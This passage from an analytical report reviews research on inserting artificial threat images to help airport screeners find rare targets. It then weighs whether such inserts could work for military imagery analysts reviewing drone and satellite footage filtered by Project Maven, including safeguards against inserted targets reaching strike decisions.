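Across all 81 students, inserts raised the hit rate on ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. The hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target used in most of the inserts and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other target, though the second increase could be due to chance. The benefit of inserts did not clearly depend on feedback. With inserts, students who received no feedback still found more of the commonly inserted target, but only students who received feedback improved on the other target, and their gain was small.

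The students with feedback had a higher hit rate overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. Becker and colleagues credit the feedback, but this comparison includes displays searched without any inserts, when neither group got feedback. Some of the gap may come from differences between the students in the two groups, or from feedback that improved later searches. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in how much inserts helped.

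Differences in how hard the inserts were to find may explain much of the disagreement with Wilkinson. An insert can make targets seem more common only if the searcher knows about it. Students without feedback missed about 30% of the inserts, so they noticed around 35 of the 50. If the people in Wilkinson's experiment found artificial faults about as often as real ones, those without feedback noticed about 19 of the 40 in an hour. Those given full feedback would have learned of all 40.

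Feedback could also have helped more in Wilkinson's experiment because people had to keep watch for an hour. Feedback may keep people alert, or show them what a subtle fault looks like. Both would matter less to a student looking for a plain letter T over a few hundred displays.

Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the information in feedback from its motivating effect. Students watched two-digit numbers for half an hour and pressed a key when the digits were equal or differed by one. Such pairs appeared about twice a minute. Some students saw their response time and the word "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm". Others saw a happy or an angry face, and three other groups got neutral feedback or none.

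Among the 119 students in the analysis, those who got detailed information responded faster than those with no feedback, but feedback didn't detectably improve accuracy. The faces had no detectable effect. The faster responses fit the faster detection that Mackie and colleagues found, but we can learn little about misses from this study. The task was easy enough that students got better over the half-hour instead of worse, and the feedback was about real signals, with no inserted targets.

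Airports can use TIP to give screeners feedback at almost no cost, and none of these experiments found that feedback on inserted targets made people miss more real ones. Feedback is probably most useful after a miss, because the screener would otherwise never know that the threat was there.

### How the doses compare

Inserts were far more common in these experiments than they are at airports, which typically put them into 1–4% of bags. The airport in this table is the European one with an insertion rate of 2.9%, combined with the US figure for real guns:

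| Setting | Real targets | Real and inserted targets | Inserted targets per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson | 8 an hour | 48 an hour | 5 |
| Bursts (2007) | 2% | 16% | 10 |
| *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* | 4% | 44% | 18 |
| Becker and colleagues, first experiment (scattered inserts) | 10% | 25% | 2 |
| TIP | 0.0003% | 2.9% | About 10,000 |

The airport's increase in prevalence is by far the smallest in percentage points but by far the largest as a ratio, because TIP makes threats thousands of times as common as they would otherwise be. The size of the benefit we should expect therefore depends on how detection changes with prevalence when targets are extremely rare, which nobody has measured.

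If screeners' hit rates rose with prevalence as those of Young's sonar observers did, and screeners responded to inserts as they would to real targets, inserting threats into 1% of bags would raise their hit rate about 5 percentage points above its level at 0.1% prevalence. Inserting them into 4% of bags would raise it by about 16 points.

The pooled experiments suggest a much smaller gain. In them, the criterion fell by 0.54 standard deviations for every ten-percentage-point rise in prevalence, so a four-point rise would lower it by only about 0.2 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of the criterion is 0.3, a screener with a d′ of 2.56 who misses 25% of targets would then miss about 23%. The logarithmic curve from the *Airport Scanner* game implies a far bigger gain, because raising prevalence from three per million to 3% is four tenfold increases.

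All of these estimates treat threats as a single kind of target. If guidance depends on the kind of threat, as the letter experiments suggest, the relevant rate is how often each kind appears. At least 60% of the European airport's library consisted of bombs. If guns made up a third of the rest and the software picked each image equally often, a screener would see an inserted gun in about one bag in 260, or 0.4%. Any particular object, such as one model of pistol, would appear in about one bag in 8,600.

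*Airport Scanner* players missed most items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. With TIP, guns as a category would appear more often than that, but each particular gun would appear far less often. An airport could insert more threats or use fewer kinds, but with fewer kinds, screeners could memorize the library more easily.

TIP has one practical advantage over the laboratory versions. Each laboratory insert was an extra image to search, whereas TIP for cabin baggage usually adds the threat to a bag that the screener has to examine anyway. The main extra work is reading the message and looking at the bag again after a hit. Inserting more targets would therefore add less screening time at a checkpoint than in a breast clinic, not counting any increase in false alarms.

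### Evidence from airports

The most direct field evidence comes from Catchpole, Fletcher and colleagues, who studied the introduction of TIP. Becker and colleagues report that threat detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging, which led to speculation that it kept them more alert.

The comparison is consistent with TIP improving detection, but it is weak evidence that TIP was the cause. Airports that installed TIP early may also have had newer X-ray machines, better training or more motivated managers. A fair test would assign TIP to airports at random. It would also have to measure detection with targets other than TIP's own inserts, because screeners who see inserts every day get practice at finding them.

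Cutler and Paddock suggested in 2009 that TIP, besides training and monitoring screeners, might directly help them find rare threats. They and others proposed that the benefit could depend on which images are in the library, how often inserts appear, and whether screeners get feedback on the specific threats they miss. Later laboratory results support all three suggestions to some extent, but they don't establish that TIP helps screeners find real threats.

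Companies that supply or support TIP are more confident. QinetiQ lists better motivation and vigilance among TIP's benefits. CASRA, a Swiss research organisation, sells software for analysing TIP data. Its newsletter, *Science & Security* (2018), calls the technology very valuable for keeping screeners motivated and attentive. Neither organisation supports its claim by comparing screeners who work with TIP to screeners who don't.

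TIP does not seem to prevent lapses completely. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed TIP records from an international airport, where screeners worked at the X-ray machine in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser reports that the hit rate on inserts fell by two percentage points during a session, but only when screeners checked more than 5.4 images a minute. The decline might have been larger without TIP, but the records can't show this because they exist only where TIP is running.

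A laboratory experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gives a better idea of how professional screeners respond when threats appear more often. Seventy-one screeners searched simulated cabin bags in two one-hour sessions, several weeks apart. One bag in eight contained a threat in one session, and one in two did in the other. Half of the screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, as EU rules require, and the rest worked straight through.

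When threats were more common, screeners found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Buser interprets this as a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. The researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, yet the difference in false alarms grew between the first 20 minutes and the next. Screeners evidently had to experience how common threats were before they fully adjusted, which suggests that seeing inserts may affect them more than being told to expect threats.

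Breaks did not affect how many threats the screeners found, and performance did not decline over the hour, though screeners without breaks reported more distress. CASRA cautions that the screeners knew it was a test and may have tried harder than usual. The more important limitation for TIP is that even the lower prevalence, 12.5%, was at least three times the 1–4% that inserts produce at an airport. The experiment shows that professionals respond to prevalence in the expected way, but it does not show that inserts at airport rates are enough to matter.

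TIP scores are linked to results on covert tests, but all the screeners tested worked with TIP, so the data can't show how many of the auditors' guns they would have caught without it.

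## Could inserted targets work for analysts of surveillance imagery?

Inserted targets could probably help analysts who search still images or recorded video for known kinds of object, such as missile launchers. The method is much less suited to live video and open-ended searches. It also carries a risk that airports don't face, because an artificial target that got into the records could lead someone to bomb a real place.

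### What analysts watch

ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) review is the examination of imagery from sensors such as the cameras and radars on drones and satellites. Hollock (2017), in *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, describes two very different jobs of US Air Force imagery analysts. A still-image analyst receives pictures one at a time from high-flying aircraft, looks up earlier intelligence on the place and consults colleagues. A video analyst watches a drone's feed almost as it happens.

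On a "pattern of life" mission, the drone circles one area so that the analyst can learn what normally goes on there. A whole shift may pass without any significant activity. On other missions, the analyst may follow a fleeing suspect or watch over troops under fire. In *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics*, Paul, Fendley and Gibbs (2013) also include missions such as scanning a road for bombs or looking for threats to a convoy. They report that analysts spent 80% of their time finding items of interest.

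An empty shift shows that targets can be very rare, but not how often they appear overall. The targets can also be tiny. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that the agency looks for objects that fill about 0.00002% of the field of view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. A large car fills about that share of an image covering 50 square kilometres.

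Many targets probably go unseen because nobody looks at the footage. Hollock reports that Air Force drones collected more than 30,000 hours of video a month, as much as 41 cameras recording nonstop. Wilson and Patel (2015) wrote in *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* that analysts left most video unwatched, and that the US military assumed it was missing many targets. These descriptions are about a decade old, but the amount of imagery has grown since.

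Analysts are also unlikely to get much feedback on their misses, because usually no one has a reason to watch the same footage again.

### What Project Maven passes to them

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drone video was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven's software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Analysts and commanders see the results in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines them with other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that NGA was responsible for producing the computer-vision models, and that the Pentagon moved oversight of the Maven Smart System to its Chief Digital and AI Office in March 2026.

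Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A senior official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the conflict with Iran, or about 340 a day.

Even so, analysts did much of the searching manually in early 2026, according to Pierson in *Sensing the Threat*. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, wants machines to search first by default, with manual scanning as the exception.

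Analysts therefore search under at least two conditions. Some look through raw imagery, where targets may be extremely rare, while others check the software's detections, where targets should be more common. It is unclear how much more common, because NGA gives no hit or false-alarm rates for Maven. Even a correct detection may not be a target. If software correctly labeled every truck in a city, nearly all of the trucks would be harmless. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Whitworth saying that NGA uses AI to sift through the millions of detections it receives each day.

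### Rare targets among moving objects

Laboratory studies suggest that rarity increases misses in moving scenes about as much as in still ones. Peltier, Guillory and colleagues tested this for the US Navy, which was interested in sonar and security monitoring (*The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli in a Visual Search*). People recruited online searched for a T among 25 letters. Each display lasted seven seconds, and the letters either stood still or drifted in random directions, bouncing off one another.

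In a second experiment, a new group searched the moving displays for either of two targets. The T still appeared in 10% of displays, and the researchers added a true L, which appeared in 40%. The distractors were slightly misshapen Ls.

| Display | Share with a T | Ts found | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 50% | 57% | 2% | 2.31 |
| Still | 10% | 48% | 12% | 1.76 |
| Moving | 50% | 37% | 21% | 0.65 |
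| Moving | 10% | 25% | 12% | 0.77 |
| Moving, with an L in another 40% | 10% | 44% | 31% | 0.52 |

Rarity lowered the hit rate by 9 percentage points in still displays and 12 in moving ones. Each group had only 12 to 18 people, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between those two drops. Movement lowered the hit rate more than rarity did, by about 20 points.

Peltier and colleagues consider adding a more common second target a possible remedy, because people found 44% of the rare Ts with it and 25% without it. But false alarms also rose by 19 points. People pressed one key for either letter and didn't have to show where it was, so a lucky guess counted as a hit. If people who noticed nothing guessed "target" equally often whether or not a target was present, they actually saw about 15% of the Ts without the second target and 19% with it. That would suggest the second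 target mostly made people guess more. An analyst has to say what the target is and where, so such guesses would be of little use.

In these displays, people could still recognise the target object at a glance. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) used a target event that unfolded over time. People watched 8 to 20 grey disks that kept fading and returning, and looked for one that stayed faint too long. They missed a larger share of these events when the probability of an event was 25% than when it was 75%.

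The researchers also tried a practice from lifeguarding. A red circle occasionally flashed on the screen, and half of the people had to respond to it. This made people miss more of the common events without helping them find more of the rare ones, so the gap between the two narrowed. The result fits the earlier finding that inserts help people find only targets that look like the inserts, since a red flash looks nothing like a disk that stays faint. A surveillance insert would have to resemble the real event, and a prompt that only checks whether an analyst is awake could do harm.

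None of these people were analysts, and even the rare targets were common by military standards. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues did test eight professional analysts of radar images, along with eight novices and eight people, mostly radar engineers, who worked with such images but didn't search them for a living. Each person searched 20 pairs of images for the kinds of target that the analysts looked for at work. One image in each pair showed the scene, and the other showed what had changed in it.

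The analysts gave the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the engineers' group and 57% for the novices. They were also the fastest, averaging 9.5 seconds, while the engineers' group took 14.5 and the novices 22.4. The analysts first looked at the target after about two seconds.

Half of the image pairs contained a target, so this experiment can't show how rarity affects analysts, but it illustrates how difficult their task can be. If the analysts made misses and false alarms equally often, their accuracy of 74% corresponds to a d′ of only about 1.3. At that d′, analysts can't find many more targets without raising many more false alarms.

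### How the work differs from baggage screening

A screener's list of prohibited items changes slowly, while an analyst's targets depend on the questions that commanders are asking that week. NGA also wants analysts to look for unknown behaviour at unknown locations, so some searches have no defined target. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Whitworth said that the threats that kept him awake were those that he or his analysts might miss. NGA wants Maven to find anomalies as well as known objects. An insert library can include unusual objects, but only those that someone has thought of.

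A single image is enough to identify a gun, but a truck may matter only because it has visited the same house three nights in a row. To test whether an analyst would notice, the software would have to insert the truck on all three nights. The truck's movements would also have to fit local conditions, such as which roads are open and when people go to work. In *Patterns of Analyst Attention*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2018) used video game characters to build animated surveillance scenes for a laboratory study. Animation gave them full control over each event, but anyone expecting real footage would recognise the scenes as artificial.

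Analysts often have several sources of information on the same scene. Paul and colleagues describe video overlaid with data from radar, maps and other sensors. If an artificial truck appears in the video but not on the radar, an alert analyst will know it is an insert. The analyst may also learn that anything that appears in only one source is artificial, and dismiss a real truck that the radar missed. The software would have to insert matching traces into every source, or it could be used only for work that relies on a single source.

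Analysts also can't open a bag to check what they saw, as airport screeners can, so they may never find out whether a report was right. This makes inserts more valuable than at an airport, because they might be the only feedback an analyst gets. But the difficulty of checking reports also makes false alarms hard to count, so a rise in them could go unnoticed.

Finally, Pierson reports that opponents modify vehicles and use camouflage and deception, so software trained on a fixed set of images soon goes out of date. An insert library would have the same problem. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, which may be too slow if an army repaints its launchers every few months. The inserts would also need to be detailed, because an analyst choosing a target may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. New images of camouflaged equipment are often highly classified, so the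 people who make the inserts may not be allowed to see them.

### What a 3% insertion rate would mean

Suppose an analyst searches 1,000 clips, one of which contains a real target, and the software inserts artificial targets into 30 of them (3%). Of the 31 targets, 97% are then artificial. When the analyst sees what is plainly a missile launcher, there is only one chance in 31 that it is real, so it would be sensible to assume it is a test.

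The analyst will not always be so certain, and will sometimes report things that aren't targets. The next table assumes that the analyst finds 75% of targets and reports 3% of clips without one, like the cautious screener described earlier. The last row shows what would happen if inserts made the analyst less strict, so that these rates rose to 90% and 10%:

| Situation | Reports per 1,000 clips | Chance that a report is a real target |
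|---|---|---|
| No inserts | 31 | 1 in 41 |
| 3% inserts, not yet revealed | 52 | 1 in 70 |
| 3% inserts, after the system reveals them | 30 | 1 in 40 |
| 3% inserts, revealed, with a less strict analyst | 98 | 1 in 109 |

Without an immediate message, the analyst has good reason to take every report less seriously. Once the system identifies the inserts, the remaining reports are as credible as they would have been without inserts. In the last row, analysts find more of the real targets, but whoever acts on their findings has to sort through three times as many reports.

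These numbers depend on the invented rate of one real target per 1,000 clips. If real targets were ten times as rare, 99.7% of the targets would be artificial.

Inserts could also show how well analysts search. Airport screeners had to be shown between 93 and 189 inserts before their hit rates were reliable enough to compare groups. If 3% of clips contained an insert, an analyst would have to search about 3,100 to 6,300 clips to reach that number. Those clips would contain only three to six real targets, far too few to give a useful score.

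How long this takes depends on the length of a clip:

| Clip length | Inserts per eight-hour shift | Shifts needed for 93–189 inserts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 86 | 1–2 |
| 1 minute | 14 | 6–13 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 32–66 |

Video has no natural unit, so a rate of "3%" could mean an interruption every five or six minutes or one every few hours. Inserts per hour would be a clearer measure. The airport figures are only a starting point, because analysts may differ from one another more or less than screeners do. Judging an individual analyst by a score would require many more inserts.

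In live video, an insert can also make the analyst miss a real event, because the drone's camera keeps filming while the analyst examines an artificial truck. If 1,000 one-minute clips contain 30 inserts, and each insert occupies the analyst for half a minute, a brief real event has a 1.5% chance of happening during those 15 minutes. That risk may be acceptable on a quiet pattern-of-life mission, but not when the analyst is protecting troops under fire.

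### Keeping artificial targets out of the record

A false report of a missile launcher can spread much further than an artificial gun, which affects only one bag. NGA notes that Maven's detections feed into several other platforms, and that it wants to turn more of its analysts' recorded observations into labels for training its models. An artificial launcher that ended up in those records could mislead planners and later train the software to detect launchers that aren't there.

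Inserts would greatly outnumber real targets, so leaving even a small share of them in the record would matter. In the example with 1,000 clips, analysts would report 22.5 inserts for every 0.75 real targets. If the system failed to remove just 1% of the reported inserts, the record would contain three artificial targets for every ten real ones.

Someone might act on an inserted target before the system reveals that it is artificial. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in an exercise, one unit using Maven cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. The US Army wants units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, about which targets to choose or dismiss. Revealing inserts at the end of a shift, or even after ten minutes, might therefore be too late.

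The system would therefore need several safeguards:

- It adds the artificial target only to the copy on the analyst's screen, and never to the stored imagery.
- When the analyst marks an insert, it shows a message and blocks the report before anyone else can see it.
- After a hit, it shows the same clip again without the insert, in case there is also a real target.
- After a miss, it reveals the insert as soon as the clip ends.
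- It keeps a permanent list of inserts, which a separate program compares with every report, database entry and proposed strike.
- If the link to that list fails, it stops inserting.

Software can't stop an analyst from reporting an inserted target out loud. Paul and colleagues describe a mission commander in constant contact with the drone's pilot, its sensor operator and the imagery supervisor. If a video analyst says "launcher by the east gate", the crew may turn the camera before a message appears saying that the launcher was inserted. Inserts are a poor fit for live missions in which analysts speak directly to people who can act. They fit still images better, because an analyst works on one picture at a time and then writes a report that the system can hold back.

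### Before or after the filter?

When a machine filter selects what the analyst sees, the software can insert targets before or after the filter. Inserting them before it tests the machine and the analyst together. If the filter passes 90 of 100 inserts and the analyst finds 69 of those 90, together they have found 69% of the inserts. Because the software tracks where each insert was lost, it can also attribute 10 of the misses to the filter and 21 to the analyst.

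But a filter makes inserts more common in what it passes, just as it does with real targets. Take the earlier filter, which passes 90% of targets and 1% of non-targets, and put inserts into 30 of 1,000 clips before it. The analyst would receive about 38 clips:

| | Incoming clips | Clips the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted targets | 30 | 27 |
| Real target | 1 | 0.9 |
| No target | 969 | 9.7 |

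Nearly three-quarters of the clips the analyst sees would be artificial, and the analyst's workload would more than triple. To make inserts 3% of the clips that reach the analyst, the software would need to add only about 370 per million incoming clips. That would still be enough to estimate the filter's hit rate to within about three percentage points.

Early insertion has two further problems. Detection software may react to traces of digital editing that no person would notice, so it might detect inserts at a much higher or lower rate than real targets. And because Maven automatically passes its detections to other platforms, an insert could get into a database without any analyst reporting it.

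Inserting targets after the filter avoids both problems and lets managers control how often analysts see a target. The scores would then measure only the analysts' performance, so an analyst could find every insert even if the filter had discarded half of the real targets. The inserts would also need the same boxes and confidence scores that the software gives real detections, or analysts could tell them apart.

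The filter and the analysts can be tested separately. Engineers can run thousands of artificial or archived targets through a copy of the filter without showing them to anyone, and software can insert a smaller number into the images that analysts receive from the live filter. A few targets inserted before the live filter could then show whether the filter and the analysts together perform as well as the separate results predict.

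### Objections and possible replies

Inserts may draw analysts' attention to familiar targets and away from new ones. In the letter experiments, the benefit was largely limited to the kinds of target that people saw in inserts. If an analyst sees 30 artificial launchers for every real target of any kind, they may well start looking for launchers and overlook less familiar targets. This is the most serious objection for an agency that worries most about threats it hasn't thought of.

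A varied library of inserts should help, but managers would need to check. They could leave a few known kinds of target out of the library and test how well analysts find them. If analysts found fewer of these targets than before, the inserts would be narrowing the search. Managers could also keep inserts away from analysts whose job is to look for anomalies.

Realistic video is hard to make. Even with still X-ray images, screeners at one airport found a flaw or an unlikely scenario in a third of the inserts. An artificial truck in a drone video has to cast a shadow that matches the time of day, stay in place when the camera moves, pass behind trees and raise dust on a dirt road. NGA is exploring artificial examples for training its models, so some of the necessary skills may already exist. But an image good enough to train software may not fool an analyst.

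The simplest option is to insert a whole archived clip or image containing a real, confirmed target, as some airports do with hold baggage and Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Everything in the picture is then genuine, but the analyst might still notice if the season or buildings don't match, or if earlier intelligence on the place contradicts what the picture shows. Archived material would therefore work best in wide searches of unfamiliar areas, and hardly at all for a village the analyst has watched for months. It also can't replace part of a live feed, because it would hide what was really happening.

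More false alarms could lead to deaths. Inserted targets often make people more willing to report a target, and the radar analysts' results suggest this could produce many false alarms. With a d′ of 1.3, an analyst who wanted to find 90% of targets would have to report nearly half of the images that had no target. An analyst's report doesn't start a strike by itself, and Whitworth stresses NGA's duty to distinguish combatants from everyone else. But later checks may weaken if there are more reports and less time for each decision.

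For this reason, scoring only hits would be dangerous. The system should also insert archived clips that other evidence has shown to be harmless, including confusing ones such as farm machinery under a tarpaulin. Managers could then calculate both d′ and the criterion, and stop the inserts if false alarms rose too far. Analysts who reported a harmless clip would also get useful feedback. These clips need the same safeguards as artificial targets, because someone could act on a false report of an old scene.

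Analysts may resent the monitoring. Pierson describes a profession that trains and rewards people for their personal judgement, and that already worries about what will be left for them if machines process the imagery first. A hidden test on every shift could add to that worry, especially if a low score affected promotion. Some might also report anything doubtful to protect their scores. Airport screeners said that threat image projection made their work more engaging, so resentment isn't inevitable. It would probably help to tell analysts about the inserts in advance, show each person their own results and give managers only team averages.

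### Separate tests and covert exercises

An organisation can avoid most of these dangers by testing analysts away from their real work. Wilson and Patel describe such a test at Fort Huachuca, a US Army base in Arizona. Analysts searched prepared videos for known targets in four ten-minute scenarios, and the researchers recorded what share of the targets the analysts found, how long they took and how accurate their notes were. The test was meant to evaluate new software, but the same design would work for evaluating analysts.

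A separate test can't contaminate operational records, and it can measure false alarms as easily as hits. However, analysts know it is a test and expect to find something, so they would probably perform better than they do at work, just as the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. A separate test also doesn't make targets more common during a quiet shift. Short practice sessions between stretches of real work might, but the effect of a brief period of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images.

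Covert exercises would be more realistic than inserting targets into video. A commander could park a real launcher or an inflatable decoy on a training range and see whether the analysts covering that area report it. Every sensor would pick up the same object, and nobody would have to edit the video. An exercise could also use a new kind of camouflage, and it would test the filter, the analyst and everyone the analyst reports to.

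Such exercises cost far more than software inserts, so there could be only a few a year. They are practical only on ground that friendly forces control, where analysts may not expect an enemy. Anyone who could order a strike would have to know about the exercise beforehand. Like covert tests at airports, these exercises would be most useful for checking whether people who score well on inserts also find real objects.

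### Military precedents

It is unclear whether any armed force already inserts artificial targets into its analysts' imagery. NGA's public description of its AI work doesn't mention the practice, but a military that used it would have good reasons to keep it secret.

The closest military precedent is probably the insertion of artificial signals into sonar watches. Operators who got feedback detected targets faster, with only a modest increase in false alarms. Like a video analyst, a sonar operator watches a continuous display and can't check a suspected target by opening a bag, as a baggage screener can. But a faint sonar signal is much easier to imitate than a truck, which has to look right from every angle, and the experiments tested only whether operators found the kinds of signal they were looking for.
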